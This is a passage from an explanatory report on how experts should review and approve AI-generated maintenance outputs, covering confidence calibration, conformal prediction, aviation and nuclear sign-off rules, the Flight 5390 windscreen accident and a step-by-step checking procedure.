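In an extreme case from Gupta's tests of language models on the help-desk tickets, one GPT-4o-mini setup gave every ticket a confidence of 1.0 and got 46% right. After calibration, every ticket had a score of 0.48, which was close to the actual accuracy but didn't help in choosing which tickets a person should see, because the scores were all the same. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.80, seven of the eight language-model setups sent every ticket to a person. The models were small and had no descriptions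 of the categories, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately a leading model would sort the tickets.

### Three tiers for vehicle security flaws

*When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these signals in a system for car security. Public databases describe flaws in vehicle software, but a carmaker also needs to know what an attacker could do with each flaw. The system matches each description to an industry catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, and one flaw can have several correct matches.

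GPT-5.2 proposes matches by first choosing the goals and then the methods for each goal. It does this five times, and the system records how often each match appears. In a separate run, the same model then extracts the facts from the description and rates whether they support a match, contradict it or are enough to decide. A small statistical model combines these results into one calibrated score.

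The score puts each match into one of three tiers. The system accepts matches in the AUTO tier without review and sends those in the REVIEW tier to an analyst. Matches that score below 0.10 stay in the HOLD tier until there is more evidence.

The researchers tested the system on 58 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, for which experts had identified 98 correct matches. It proposed 185 matches, of which 73 were correct. The table shows the results at three thresholds for AUTO.

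| Setting | Threshold | AUTO | Wrong in AUTO | REVIEW | Right in REVIEW | HOLD (all wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.74 | 49 | 6 | 129 | 30 | 7 |
| Balanced | 0.38 | 83 | 23 | 95 | 13 | 7 |
| Loose | 0.21 | 125 | 58 | 53 | 6 | 7 |

The loose setting saves analysts a lot of work, but nearly half of what it accepts is wrong. The strict setting accepts only six wrong matches but leaves analysts 129 matches to check, most of them wrong.

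Heo and colleagues intend the strict setting for matches that enter a carmaker's register without further review, but six of the 49 matches at that setting, about 12%, were still wrong. If a review costs 50 and catches 70% of errors, it would pay to check these matches as well whenever an error costs more than about 580. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is wide, from about 4% to 22%. The cost formula applies to each match separately, and matches that score just above the threshold are probably less reliable than the tier's average.

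No threshold can recover the 25 correct matches that the system never proposed. A perfect reviewer who examined all 185 proposals would still find only 73 of the 98 correct matches. In 14 of the 25 missed cases, the model identified the attacker's goal but missed the method, and in another eight it missed the goal. The descriptions explain a technical defect and often don't mention what an attacker would want from it. A reviewer can notice such omissions only by reading the original description as well as the proposals. A missing step in a repair procedure is also noticeable only by checking the source, which is one reason to give the reviewer the manual along with the model's answer.

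The check against evidence contributed far more than the repeated runs. The researchers measured how often a correct match scored higher than an incorrect one, where 50% would be chance. The full system reached 86.8%. Removing the repeated runs lowered this only slightly, to 85.1%, but removing the evidence check lowered it to 70.5%.

The same model did the proposing and the checking, and the researchers have not yet tried a checker from another company. Another company's model might catch more errors, but it would not be an independent check. Sánchez found that models from the six companies tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, most of the models failed 47% under the original grading and 14% under a revised grading. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also cites a large evaluation in which raw agreement made judge models look better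 than they were, because some agreement occurs by chance.

### Lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance Using Conformal Prediction* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) applied it to 4,430 aircraft defect reports in a US Federal Aviation Administration database. The paper uses a simple text classifier, not a language model, to read a short description of a defect and assign a code for the aircraft system or component involved.

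The researchers trained the classifier on the oldest 70% of the reports and set the next 10%, about 443, aside for calibration. In the standard method, the program records the score that the classifier gave the correct code for each of these reports. It then ranks the 443 scores from best to worst and uses the 400th as the cut-off, because about 90% of the correct codes scored at least that well. For a new report, it lists every code that meets the cut-off. If only one qualifies, the mechanic has a fairly firm suggestion, and if many do, the report should go to an expert.

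On the newest 20% of the reports, the lists contained the correct code 91.9% of the time, slightly above the 90% target. This rate, called coverage, doesn't measure how useful the lists are, since a list of every code in the system would have perfect coverage. Accuracy was much lower, with the classifier's first choice correct only 50.9% of the time. The correct code was among its first three choices 68.3% of the time, so at least 23.6% of the lists must have contained more than three codes.

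The 90% is also an average over all reports, so lists for common defects could do better than that while lists for rare and dangerous ones do much worse. The guarantee holds only if new reports resemble the ones set aside for calibration. The program did worse at maintenance stations whose reports it had not learned from, so a company shouldn't calibrate at one depot and assume that the result holds at the others.

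Repair instructions are harder to handle than codes because nobody can list every possible answer. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes several adaptations for free text. In one, the model declines to answer often enough to keep the rate of false answers below a limit. In another, software removes doubtful statements until the rest of the answer is true with a chosen probability. This could be risky in a repair manual because a doubtful statement might be a necessary step or warning.

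All of these methods need answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. If experts disagree about the marks, as they did in the 2023 materials study, the guarantee depends on whose marks the researchers use.

### Leaving the field blank

In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 maintenance records from wind farms. The model rated its confidence in each label as High, Medium or Low, which the researchers call a self-assessment, "not a calibrated probability". The software accepted a label only if the rating was High and the model had not flagged it for human review. If a system code was rejected, the software kept the old code. For any other rejected label, it entered "Not enough information".

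This is a sensible default for an output in the middle class, since an empty field usually does less harm than a false one. To see how well it worked, Malyi compared 800 of the records with the technicians' notes. Outputs with the highest confidence rating, High, were more reliable in some fields than in others. Malyi approved 94% of the changed system codes and 88% of the named failure modes, but only 65% of the changed maintenance types, which record whether a job was a repair, an inspection or something else. That suggests about 1,200 wrong changes of maintenance type across the whole archive, all rated High.

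Many of the blanks were mistakes too. Of the 169 sampled records with "Not enough information" as the failure mode, Malyi agreed with only 79. In the other 90, the notes supported a more informative entry or showed that nothing had failed. Most of the blanks in the archive arose because the software also left the failure mode blank whenever it had not identified the repair. Nobody will look at these blanks again unless the site puts them in a queue.

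For maintenance types, a site could ignore the ratings and send every changed label to an expert. Changed labels make up 22% of the archive. Malyi approved 99% of the unchanged labels, but under a more lenient standard, where a label passed unless the notes clearly contradicted it.

### Using disagreement to order the queue

A plant that already has reliable rules for reading its records can use a model to flag possible errors in the results. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, describes a system that uses fixed rules, including a table of the plant's abbreviations, to extract causes of failure from a rice plant's work orders. Raj tested it on 400 synthetic work orders and 28 diagnosis questions, and the system's first answer was right 82.1% of the time. When Raj let a language model override the rules, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Some orders for genuine failures were labelled "Preventive", and the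 model took the label literally and reclassified worn parts as planned work, which removed 99 failures from the data.

Raj then used the model as a second reader. If the model's answer differs from a rule's, the system keeps the rule's answer but lowers the confidence assigned to it, which moves it up the review queue. The model can also fill some fields that the rules left empty. With this arrangement, diagnosis accuracy was again 82.1%, and accuracy in identifying the repair action rose from 93% to 95%.

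The drop to 75.0% is weak evidence because it is a difference of two questions out of 28. The 99 lost failures are stronger evidence. The test also favoured the rules, since Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the work orders, and real records would contain abbreviations that the rules don't cover. But it makes sense to send disagreements between the rules and the model to a person even if the model turns out to read the records more accurately.

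The queue in Plant Memory starts with the lowest-confidence facts. That works well within one consequence class, but a queue that mixed classes would put a low-confidence failure code ahead of a high-confidence torque value. The system also lets a reviewer verify every fact above a chosen confidence level in one action. A site should disable this feature for outputs in high consequence classes, because it records a sign-off for statements that nobody has read.

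### Reviewing everything or only part of it

The case for reviewing every output is strongest when a system is new, because its error rate is unknown and its scores are uncalibrated. Each reviewed output provides data for measuring the error rate and calibrating the scores. Selective review also has an inherent weakness, because the errors it releases are the ones with the highest scores. These include the six errors in the strict AUTO tier and the roughly 1,200 wrong maintenance types.

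The main argument against having an expert check every output is the time it would take. GPT-5.4 labelled the wind-turbine archive in under seven hours for $369, while an expert who spent one minute on each record would need about 270 hours. Checking everything could also reduce safety, since someone who has just approved 500 correct failure codes may read the next torque value less carefully.

An expert should permanently review all outputs in the high class, because the danger of a confident error outweighs the cost of review. For the middle class, a site should begin by reviewing everything, then review less once it has enough results to set a threshold for skipping review. If it expects 93% of outputs near the threshold to be right, it needs about 300 reviewed outputs to estimate that figure to within three percentage points. The expert should still check a random sample of the outputs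 that skip review, because otherwise nobody would find out if the error rate rose. The site also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the model, the prompt or the equipment. A garage that produces five such outputs a week would need more than a year to collect 300, so it might as well review them all.

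## Who may approve an output

A person approving a model's torque value needs to be competent in that particular task, authorized by law or an employer to approve the value, and independent of whoever produced it. People often meet only two of these requirements.

A service manager may have authority to release every job in the building without ever having rebuilt an automatic gearbox. If a model gives a figure for a clutch clearance, that manager can tell whether it looks plausible but not whether it is right for this gearbox, so the manager's signature does very little to verify the figure.

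A mechanic who has rebuilt two hundred of those gearboxes might see at once that the figure is wrong. But if the front desk can release the job anyway, the mechanic has only given advice. If nobody has settled who approves the output, colleagues may take the mechanic's silence for approval.

Independence matters because people who check their own work tend to repeat their own mistakes. Suppose a mechanic misreads the gearbox code and types the wrong one into a chatbot, which gives the correct clearance for the wrong gearbox. If the mechanic then checks the manual under the same wrong code, the two figures will match.

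### Flight 5390

On 10 June 1990, the captain's windscreen blew out on a British Airways jet climbing through about 17,300 feet. The jet was carrying 81 passengers from Birmingham to Malaga. The escaping air pulled the captain halfway through the opening, and cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot flew to Southampton and landed 22 minutes later. The captain survived with frostbite and several broken bones.

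*Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, explains the cause. The airline had replaced the windscreen during the night shift of 8–9 June and had not flown the aircraft again before the accident. Of the 90 bolts holding the new windscreen in place, 84 were about 0.026 inches thinner than the parts catalogue specified, and the other six were the right thickness but a tenth of an inch too short.

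One shift maintenance manager did the job and was solely responsible for its quality. The manager had the authority to do this. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's regulator, had approved procedures for many airlines that let a single authorised engineer do most jobs and sign for them without supervision or an independent check.

The manager's competence is harder to judge. The investigators described inadequate care, poor trade practices and unsuitable equipment, which they thought reflected a long-standing disregard for procedure. The licensing system was unlikely to reveal such habits, because the CAA set no examination for renewal and normally renewed a licence if the engineer had done six months of suitable work in the previous two years.

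British rules required a second inspection of some work, mainly on flight controls. In 1985 the CAA extended the requirement to "vital points", where one mistake in assembly could cause a catastrophe. The One-Eleven was old enough to be exempt, but the manufacturer would not have classed the windscreen as a vital point anyway, because the CAA applied the term to single points and not to parts with many fasteners. Far fewer than 90 bolts could have held the windscreen against the cabin pressure, so a few bad ones would not have mattered.

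That reasoning holds for bolts that fail one at a time, but here one wrong choice affected 84 bolts at once. A model's output can also affect many parts at once. If it gives the wrong torque for a wheel nut, a mechanic will apply that torque to every nut on the wheel and, if the workshop saves the answer, to the wheel nuts on every car of that type. A site that grades outputs by consequence should therefore count how many times people will apply each one.

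A second person would probably have caught the mistake if that person had used the right reference. Part numbers appeared only on the packets, but the heads of the thin bolts had 27% less area than those of the correct ones. British Airways later used this difference to check the rest of its One-Elevens by eye. An inspector who compared the new bolts with the old ones would have been less likely to notice the mistake, because 78 of the 80 old bolts that investigators recovered were also the wrong type. They were too short, though they had held the previous windscreen for four years.

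Feel did not reveal the problem either, because in tests a thin bolt slipping in its nut felt the same as the clutch of a torque-limiting screwdriver releasing at a low setting. Nobody was required to pressurise the cabin on the ground after the repair, so the first test of the windscreen took place in flight, with passengers on board.

### Aviation in the United States

US rules deal separately with the instructions a mechanic follows, the person who approves the work and the person who inspects it.

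eCFR's *Performance rules (general)*, section 43.13 of the US aviation regulations, requires mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or maintenance instructions, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The section does not prohibit a mechanic from asking a chatbot where to find a procedure, but the mechanic must then work from the procedure itself, because a plausible answer from a chatbot is not by itself an acceptable method.

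People in the trade disagree about how broadly to read "other methods." According to the FAA's advisory circular *AC 120-77A*, airlines may write their own methods into their manuals if the agency finds them acceptable. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), which represents repair businesses, prefers a broad reading. In *The Exposure Edition* (2026), ARSA argues that a method is acceptable if it leaves the part in at least its original condition, and quotes the FAA as accepting in 2024 that even an older edition of a manual could qualify.

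The association has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but its reading would not let a mechanic act on a fresh answer from a model. It also expects a method to be technically sound and repeatable. A model may give a different answer tomorrow, so somebody would first have to test the method, write it down and decide that it was acceptable. Somebody would also have to decide that an old manual was acceptable. A repair station may have good reasons to keep using last year's edition, but a model's answer may draw on that edition without anyone having made that decision.

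The next control is the signature. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* requires a maintenance record to describe the work, give the date and name whoever did it. The person approving the work then signs and adds the number and type of their certificate. The signature returns the aircraft to service "only for the work performed", so a mechanic who signs for a new fuel pump has not approved the brakes. (Airlines keep their records under a separate part of the regulations, but they too must identify the individual who approves the work.) An expert who signs off a model's output should be equally specific. "Checked, OK" at the foot of a two-page answer doesn't show whether the expert checked the diagnosis, the part number or both.

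Section 43.7 lists who may approve an aircraft's return to service. Software is not on the list, which includes certificated mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers, airlines, and private pilots who have done minor upkeep on their own aircraft.

Under eCFR's *General privileges and limitations*, certificated mechanics may approve a job only if they have done that work satisfactorily before, or have shown that they can do it, either to the FAA or under the direct supervision of someone with experience of it. They must also understand the manufacturer's current instructions for the specific operation. An industrial site could adopt this test almost unchanged. For example, the person who approves a model's procedure for replacing a pump seal should have replaced that kind of seal before and be able to follow the manual for that pump.

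eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* sets the strictest rules, which apply to airlines. Each airline must list the jobs that could endanger a flight if someone did them badly or used the wrong parts or materials. Every job on the list must be examined by a qualified inspector who is certificated, properly trained and authorised by the airline, and nobody may inspect their own work. The airline keeps a list of its inspectors by name, with the inspections each may perform, and tells each inspector in writing the limits of their authority.

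The same regulations guard against one person making the same mistake twice. Twin-engine airliners that fly far from any airport depend on one engine if the other fails, so an airline should avoid working on both engines during the same visit. If it can't, it must use a different technician for each engine, or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one technician, and it must test the result. Two technicians who both ask the same model for an oil-filler torque would satisfy the wording of this rule but could still make the same error on both engines, so at least one of them should get the figure from the manual.

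### Europe and Britain

European maintenance organisations authorise certain employees, called certifying staff, to sign for the release of aircraft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1963* (2021) contains much of the present wording of the rules, which has applied since December 2022. The organisation must assess each signer's competence, qualifications and capability before issuing or renewing the authorisation, and must provide further training every two years. The people who monitor compliance are responsible for issuing authorisations, which makes it harder for a production manager who is behind schedule to appoint a lenient signer.

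Certifying staff may release the aircraft only after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered. Before a repair, with few exceptions, only they or another specifically authorised person may decide whether a defect seriously endangers the flight or can wait, and they must base that decision on the approved maintenance data. A model may suggest that repairing a leak can wait, but it can't make that decision.

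The rules on work cards, the sheets mechanics follow and sign, are relevant to AI-written instructions. An organisation must either copy the maintenance data onto the card accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual. It may change an instruction only through a set procedure, and it must show that the new version is at least as good and tell the original's author about the change. A model that turns a manual page into a friendlier checklist and drops a step has changed the instruction, even if nobody intended it.

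Long or complex tasks must also appear on the card in clear stages. In 1990 the manufacturer's manual divided the windscreen job into steps, but British Airways' paperwork treated it as a single stage. One signature on a long AI-generated procedure has the same weakness, because nobody can tell which steps the signer considered.

After a critical task, where a mistake could directly endanger the flight, the organisation must use a method to catch errors. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. The CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* says some jobs need a combination of actions, such as a visual inspection and a functional test.

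CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* gives two people separate roles in an independent inspection. The "authorised person" does or supervises the work, takes full responsibility for it and signs it off. An "independent qualified person" inspects the work before that signature and attests that it is satisfactory. The inspector needs training and experience in that specific inspection but doesn't need the authority to release the aircraft. So a site that wants a second opinion on a model's output can ask a knowledgeable colleague who has no signing authority, as long as an authorised person still makes the decision.

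If only one person is available, that person may inspect the work again, but only when the shortage was unforeseen. The CAA doesn't allow this when the organisation failed to assign a second person to the shift. Software that lets users tick "no reviewer available" should show the reason to somebody who can change the rota.

### Nuclear design

Nuclear power rules require independent checks of documents as well as finished work, which makes them a closer match for AI output. Criterion III of *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* requires someone to verify that a design is adequate. The checker can review the design, repeat the calculation by another or simpler method, or run a suitable test. The checker must not have done the original design, but may work for the same organisation.

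The criterion, reprinted in a document on engineering inspections from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), also covers translating a plant's design basis into specifications, drawings and procedures. Language models are often used for this kind of work. A model might turn a designer's pressure limit into an operating instruction, and a checker would have to compare the instruction with the limit. The amount of checking can vary with the stakes. Slides from NRC (2009) quote the requirement that quality controls be consistent with an item's importance to safety.

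A related regulation on storing spent nuclear fuel, reproduced by FindLaw, has almost the same rule as Appendix B, but it excludes from checking anyone "responsible for the original design" instead of anyone who "performed" it. The difference could matter when an engineer adopts a calculation that a model drafted. Reading Appendix B literally, the engineer might argue that the model performed the design, so the engineer may check it. That argument fails under the storage rule, because the engineer is responsible for the draft. Nobody wrote either rule with language models in mind, but the storage rule's wording is better to copy into a site's own procedure.

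Checking an output by running the model again, or by using another company's model, is a poor substitute for a second person or a different method, because the same errors tend to recur.

### Engineers' seals and car repair

US states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on drawings and reports that the public relies on. They may seal only work within their competence that they prepared themselves or had in their "responsible charge", which usually means direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who looks over a stranger's finished drawings and seals them for a fee breaks this rule even if the drawings are correct.

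The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the principle to AI, in a case where an engineer produced plans with AI-assisted drafting tools and reviewed the plans only at a high level. The plans had faulty dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the work, though it did not object to the use of the tools.

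Responsible charge and aviation's rule on independent inspection describe different jobs. An engineer has to be close to the work to seal it, while an airline inspector must have had no part in the work being inspected. For a model's output, the person who takes responsibility has to know what the model was asked, which documents it had and what its answer is for. A second person, who didn't write the question, can then check the answer without sharing the first person's assumptions. The CAA's two roles fit this division well.

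Car repair has much less of this structure. Britain and most US states do not license individual mechanics, although Michigan certifies them and many mechanics hold voluntary qualifications. Courts can punish a bad repair afterwards, as a Dallas jury did in the glued-roof case, but that verdict came almost four years after the crash. It is up to the garage to decide in advance who may approve what.

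| Field | Competence | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | The signer has done the work before and understands the current instructions | An FAA certificate and the airline's authorisation | A different person inspects the listed jobs |
| European aircraft maintenance | The employer assesses each signer before authorising them | An authorisation issued under the compliance managers | Some method of catching errors after critical tasks, such as a second inspector |
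| US nuclear design | The operator trains staff under its quality programme | The operator sets out duties in writing | Someone else verifies the design |
| US professional engineering | Engineers seal only work within their competence | A state licence | The seal itself requires no second engineer |
| Car repair in Britain and most US states | The garage decides | The garage decides | The garage decides |

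### What authorities have said about AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises treating AI as a tool, not as a human. It says an AI system "is not accountable for anything" and warns that talking about software as though it were a person blurs who is responsible for safety.

The roadmap is mainly about AI in aircraft systems, such as software that helps to fly the plane. Under it, the system's designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law puts the responsibility elsewhere, as it does for airline repairs. Under the regulations in the eCFR, each airline is primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it hires somebody else to do the maintenance. If a repair assistant gives bad advice, the airline may be able to recover money from the vendor, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

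Treating the model as a tool also means that a mechanic who uses it does not count as an independent inspector of the resulting work. A mechanic who works out a torque with a calculator and looks over the result is checking their own work, and so is one who gets the torque from a chatbot, decides it looks right and tightens the bolt. An organisation that counts the model as the worker and the mechanic as the inspector has only one person involved, but the airline rules require two.

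The expert who signs off on a brake torque or a structural repair should be someone other than the person who asked the model for it. The person who asked chose the question, supplied the details and probably wants to get on with the job. They may still review the model's draft more critically than they would their own, since people can be quite sceptical of text they did not write. If a failure would waste only a few hours, one competent user may be enough to approve the output.

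The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for the department's final action documents. This requirement covers competence and responsibility, but presumably allows employees to review results from their own prompts. The policy also ties the amount of oversight to how often and how persistently staff use a system, and to the impact of that use. It does not apply to AI used by the companies that the department regulates, so it places no duty on an airline or a garage.

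The FAA notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) required human review of everything that generative AI produced within the agency, for validity, accuracy and completeness. It also barred staff from citing AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice was an interim measure, set to be cancelled in March 2026, but the second rule would suit any workshop. A mechanic who has to justify a torque value should be able to name the manual page, and an AI assistant's answer should not count as a reason.

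Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Article 26 requires businesses that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A chatbot that suggests repair steps would not usually count as high-risk, but an AI safety component used to run an electricity or water supply could.

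The US Food and Drug Administration sent the company Purolea a warning letter over unreviewed AI-written documents. The letter shows that a regulator can enforce an ordinary duty to check without waiting for a law about AI.

### The right to refuse

Sign-off can also shift blame to the reviewer. A reviewer might, for example, receive 96 AI-written work cards in an eight-hour shift, or one every five minutes with no break. The company saves the cost of writing the cards. If a wheel comes off, investigators find the reviewer's signature, and the manager who set the pace can point to a procedure that required expert approval.

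Flight 5390 gives this objection some support, because a second signature might only have added a second person to blame if the working conditions had stayed the same. The shift manager had real failings, which the AAIB listed, but the airline's system had left one person both to do the job and to answer for its quality. The investigators also faulted local management and the quality audits, which had missed the manager's poor standards because they never looked directly at how shift managers worked.

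The person who signs off an output has to be able to reject it and stop the job. Aviation rules protect that power. Under the airline regulations in eCFR, inspection has to be organisationally separate from maintenance. Only the inspection unit's own supervisors, or a manager in charge of both functions, may overrule an inspector on a required inspection, so a maintenance supervisor can't do so to meet a deadline.

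A repair assistant should hold a dangerous output until an expert approves it. Aircraft maintenance already works this way. Under the general maintenance rules, nobody may return an aircraft to service until the record is complete, and the signature itself is the approval, so the aircraft stays on the ground while a mechanic is undecided. For some inspections, eCFR also provides wording for a refusal, in which the inspector certifies that the owner has received a list of defects. If repair software instead releases a work order after 30 minutes without a response, the expert has to act to prevent harm and may be away at the time.

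Approvers also need enough time to use their authority. European Commission rules require a maintenance organisation to plan enough working hours for inspection as well as repairs, and to consider fatigue when organising shifts. If fewer people turn up than planned, it must reassess how much work to attempt. This counters the usual temptation to keep the workload and shorten the checks. In nuclear power, another part of Appendix B requires quality staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

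Rules like these can't stop a manager from leaving an inspector who refuses to approve outputs off next month's rota. A site can count refusals to get some idea of whether reviewers are free to refuse. If about 5% of a model's outputs are wrong and a reviewer has approved 2,000 in a row, roughly 100 errors have probably gone through. Either the reviewer can't see them, which training or a better reference might fix, or the reviewer doesn't feel free to report them, in which case the site has to change how managers treat the reviewer.

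A written authorisation helps because the reviewer can cite it. An entry modelled on the airline list might let a pump technician approve part numbers, torque values and assembly steps for two named pump types, using the manufacturer's current manual. It might exclude electrical isolation and any output that answers the technician's own question. It should also name the only person who can overrule a rejection, and require that person to give a written reason.

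A mechanic who works alone can't meet the independence requirement in this way. European aviation deals with the problem partly by restricting the work. A maintenance organisation approved under the rules for smaller operators, where one person plans and does all the work, may work only on certain light aircraft, such as piston-engined aeroplanes of up to 5,700 kilograms. A sole trader could limit AI in a similar way, using a chatbot to look for likely causes of a fault but taking brake torques and structural methods straight from the manual. If the manual doesn't cover the job, the mechanic can ask the manufacturer's technical line or a colleague at another garage before starting.

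## Checking an output step by step

Reading a model's answer and finding nothing odd shows only that the answer is plausible. Before approving it, an expert has to compare it with something outside the answer, such as the manual, a calculation or the machine itself. The steps below start with the quickest checks, so that the expert can catch an answer about the wrong gearbox before spending an hour on its torque values.

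1. Identify the exact equipment. Read the model and serial numbers from the plate on the machine, not from the question somebody typed into the chatbot, and note any modifications or substitute parts. If the question described a different machine, stop and ask it again.
2. Split the output into separate claims. "Remove the four M8 bolts, fit a new gasket and tighten to 25 N·m in a cross pattern" contains five: the number of bolts, their size, the need for a new gasket, the torque and the tightening sequence. An expert who treats it as a single instruction may check the torque and skip the rest.
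3. Find each claim in the current approved source. Check the manual's revision date and the serial numbers it covers, then write the page number beside the claim. Use the manual's own index even if the model cited a page, because that page may be genuine but apply to another variant. A claim without a page number stays unverified, however sure the expert feels.
4. Check units, limits and the order of steps. Compare each number together with its unit. Find out whether it is a target or a maximum, and whether it assumes dry or oiled threads, or a cold or hot engine.
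5. Look for missing steps and warnings. This means working in the opposite direction, from the manual's procedure to the output, and ticking off each item that appears in both.
6. Test the output against physics or a measurement. A rough calculation can expose a figure that is ten times too large. For a diagnosis, a measurement is usually the decisive check, since a manual can list the possible causes of a dead motor but only a meter can show whether this motor's fuse has blown.
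7. Try the procedure at a desk and then on the equipment. At the desk, a mechanic talks through each step with the drawings and the tool list. At the machine, the mechanic first points to each part without touching anything, and then does the job under conditions where a mistake can't hurt anyone.
8. Decide, and record the decision.

Few outputs need all eight steps. For a cheap oil filter, an expert can read the engine number, look up the part in the catalogue and decide whether to sign off. A new procedure for a job in the high-consequence class needs all eight.

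### What each decision permits

| Decision | What the user may do |
|---|---|
| Approve | Use the exact text for the equipment and purpose that the expert named |
| Approve with changes | Use the corrected text only |
| Approve for limited use | Use it within stated limits, such as one machine, one purpose or an end date |
| Reject | Nothing with this output; the user needs another source |
| Refer to the manufacturer | Nothing until a reply arrives; the machine stays out of service if the fault could make it unsafe |

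An expert reviewer who rewrites half a procedure, rather than correcting one digit, has become its author. If the job is dangerous, a second person should then check the new version.

Sites should avoid a sixth option, "approved subject to checking". It releases the text without assigning anyone to check it, and a busy mechanic will probably notice only the word "approved".

### A torque value in the wrong unit

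In an illustrative example, a mechanic asks a model how tight the wheel bolts on a small car should be. The manufacturer's manual specifies 110 N·m (newton metres), but the model's answer is 110 lb-ft (pound-feet). One pound-foot is about 1.356 newton metres, so the mechanic would apply about 149 N·m, which is about 36% too much.

| Check | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Identify the car | No, because the mechanic named the right car |
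| Split the answer into claims | No, although it puts the torque on a line of its own |
| Search the manual for "110" | No, because the number is there |
| Compare the number and its unit with the manual | Yes |
| Look for missing steps and warnings | No, because nothing is missing |
| Estimate the force on the bolt | Only for some bolts |
| Talk through the job at a desk | Probably not, because the instruction is clear and easy to follow |
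| Tighten a bolt on the car | Probably not, because the wrench clicks as usual |

The third and fourth rows describe the same expert with the same page open. If the expert is looking for a match, "110" is enough. Many manuals print both units, as in "110 N·m (81 lb-ft)", which makes the error much easier to see.

The estimate of force shows how far physics can help. The force with which a bolt clamps two parts together is roughly

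F = T / (K × d)

where T is the torque, d is the bolt's diameter and K is a friction factor, often taken as 0.2 for dry steel. For a 12 mm bolt, 110 N·m gives about 46 kilonewtons and 149 N·m gives about 62. A bolt of the common strength class 8.8 can carry about 49 kilonewtons without stretching permanently, so the estimate would expose the error. A class 10.9 bolt can carry about 70, and the wrong torque would pass.

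Friction also varies a lot. If K could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the highest estimate of the force is two-thirds above the lowest, which is enough to hide a 36% error. An estimate like this is better at catching much larger errors, such as confusing inch-pounds with foot-pounds.

The expert should approve with changes, correcting the text to "110 N·m". They should also recheck every other torque in the answer, since a model that put the wrong unit on one value may have done the same with others.

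### How nuclear plants test procedures written by people

The nuclear industry has long tested procedures before relying on them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to describe how they will verify and validate their emergency operating procedures.

A glossary from the US Department of Energy, DOE (2005), defines verification of a procedure as an independent determination that it is technically correct and follows the site's rules for writing procedures. Validation establishes whether operators can carry out the procedure. For example, an instruction to close a valve within two minutes may be technically correct, but operators can't follow it if the valve is a five-minute walk from the control room.

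Older NRC guidance describes two methods for evaluating emergency procedures: a desk-top review of the procedure and related documents, and a walk-through with operators. Its checklist rates each item by its probable effect on operator performance, so that inspectors who are short of time can choose the items that matter most. A repair business could rate its own checks the same way and put isolation steps and torque values ahead of formatting.

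A workshop can test a procedure on a scrap gearbox, a spare pump or an electrical panel with the power locked off, much as nuclear plants use control-room simulators for accidents that operators can't rehearse on the reactor. A typical mechanic should try the procedure, rather than the expert who reviewed it, because an expert fills gaps from experience without noticing them. For example, an expert will drain the oil first even if the instructions omit that step.

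A successful trial is limited evidence that an output is correct. It shows that one person could complete the steps on one machine that day, but an overtightened bolt may hold for months before it fails. The comparison with the approved source therefore has to come first, and the trial can't replace it.

### When no approved source covers the job

People most want a model's answer when the manual has none. A mechanic can quickly look up a listed torque, but if the manual doesn't cover a crack in a particular bracket, a chatbot may be the only source of an immediate answer. That answer is also the hardest to check and probably the least reliable. In the flowchart tests by Gil de Avalle and colleagues, models often chose an unsupported step when the technician reported something the chart didn't cover.

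The expert should first make sure that the source doesn't contain the answer. It may be in a service bulletin, a later revision, or the manual for a bought-in component such as a bearing or a motor. Sometimes the manufacturer leaves the information out deliberately because it wants people to replace the part rather than repair it.

If there really is no instruction, a qualified engineer can assess the case. Suppose an inspector finds a corrosion pit 3 mm deep in a steel pipe whose wall was originally 8 mm thick. The pipe has a radius of 100 mm and carries water at 20 bar, or 2 newtons per square millimetre. The stress around the pipe wall is approximately

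stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

The stress is 25 newtons per square millimetre with a wall 8 mm thick, and 40 if we treat the whole wall as 5 mm thick, as it is at the pit. Ordinary pipe steel can safely carry more than 100 at room temperature, so the pipe is in no immediate danger from pressure alone.

A model could do this arithmetic and probably explain it well. But it can't determine whether the inspector measured the deepest pit, whether the pipe also vibrates, or how fast the pit is growing. If inspection records show the wall has lost 3 mm in two years, the wall could be down to 2 mm in another two years, and the stress would reach 100. The engineer might therefore approve the pipe for six months and require a new measurement at the end. The written assessment should list the measurements and assumptions so another engineer can repeat it.

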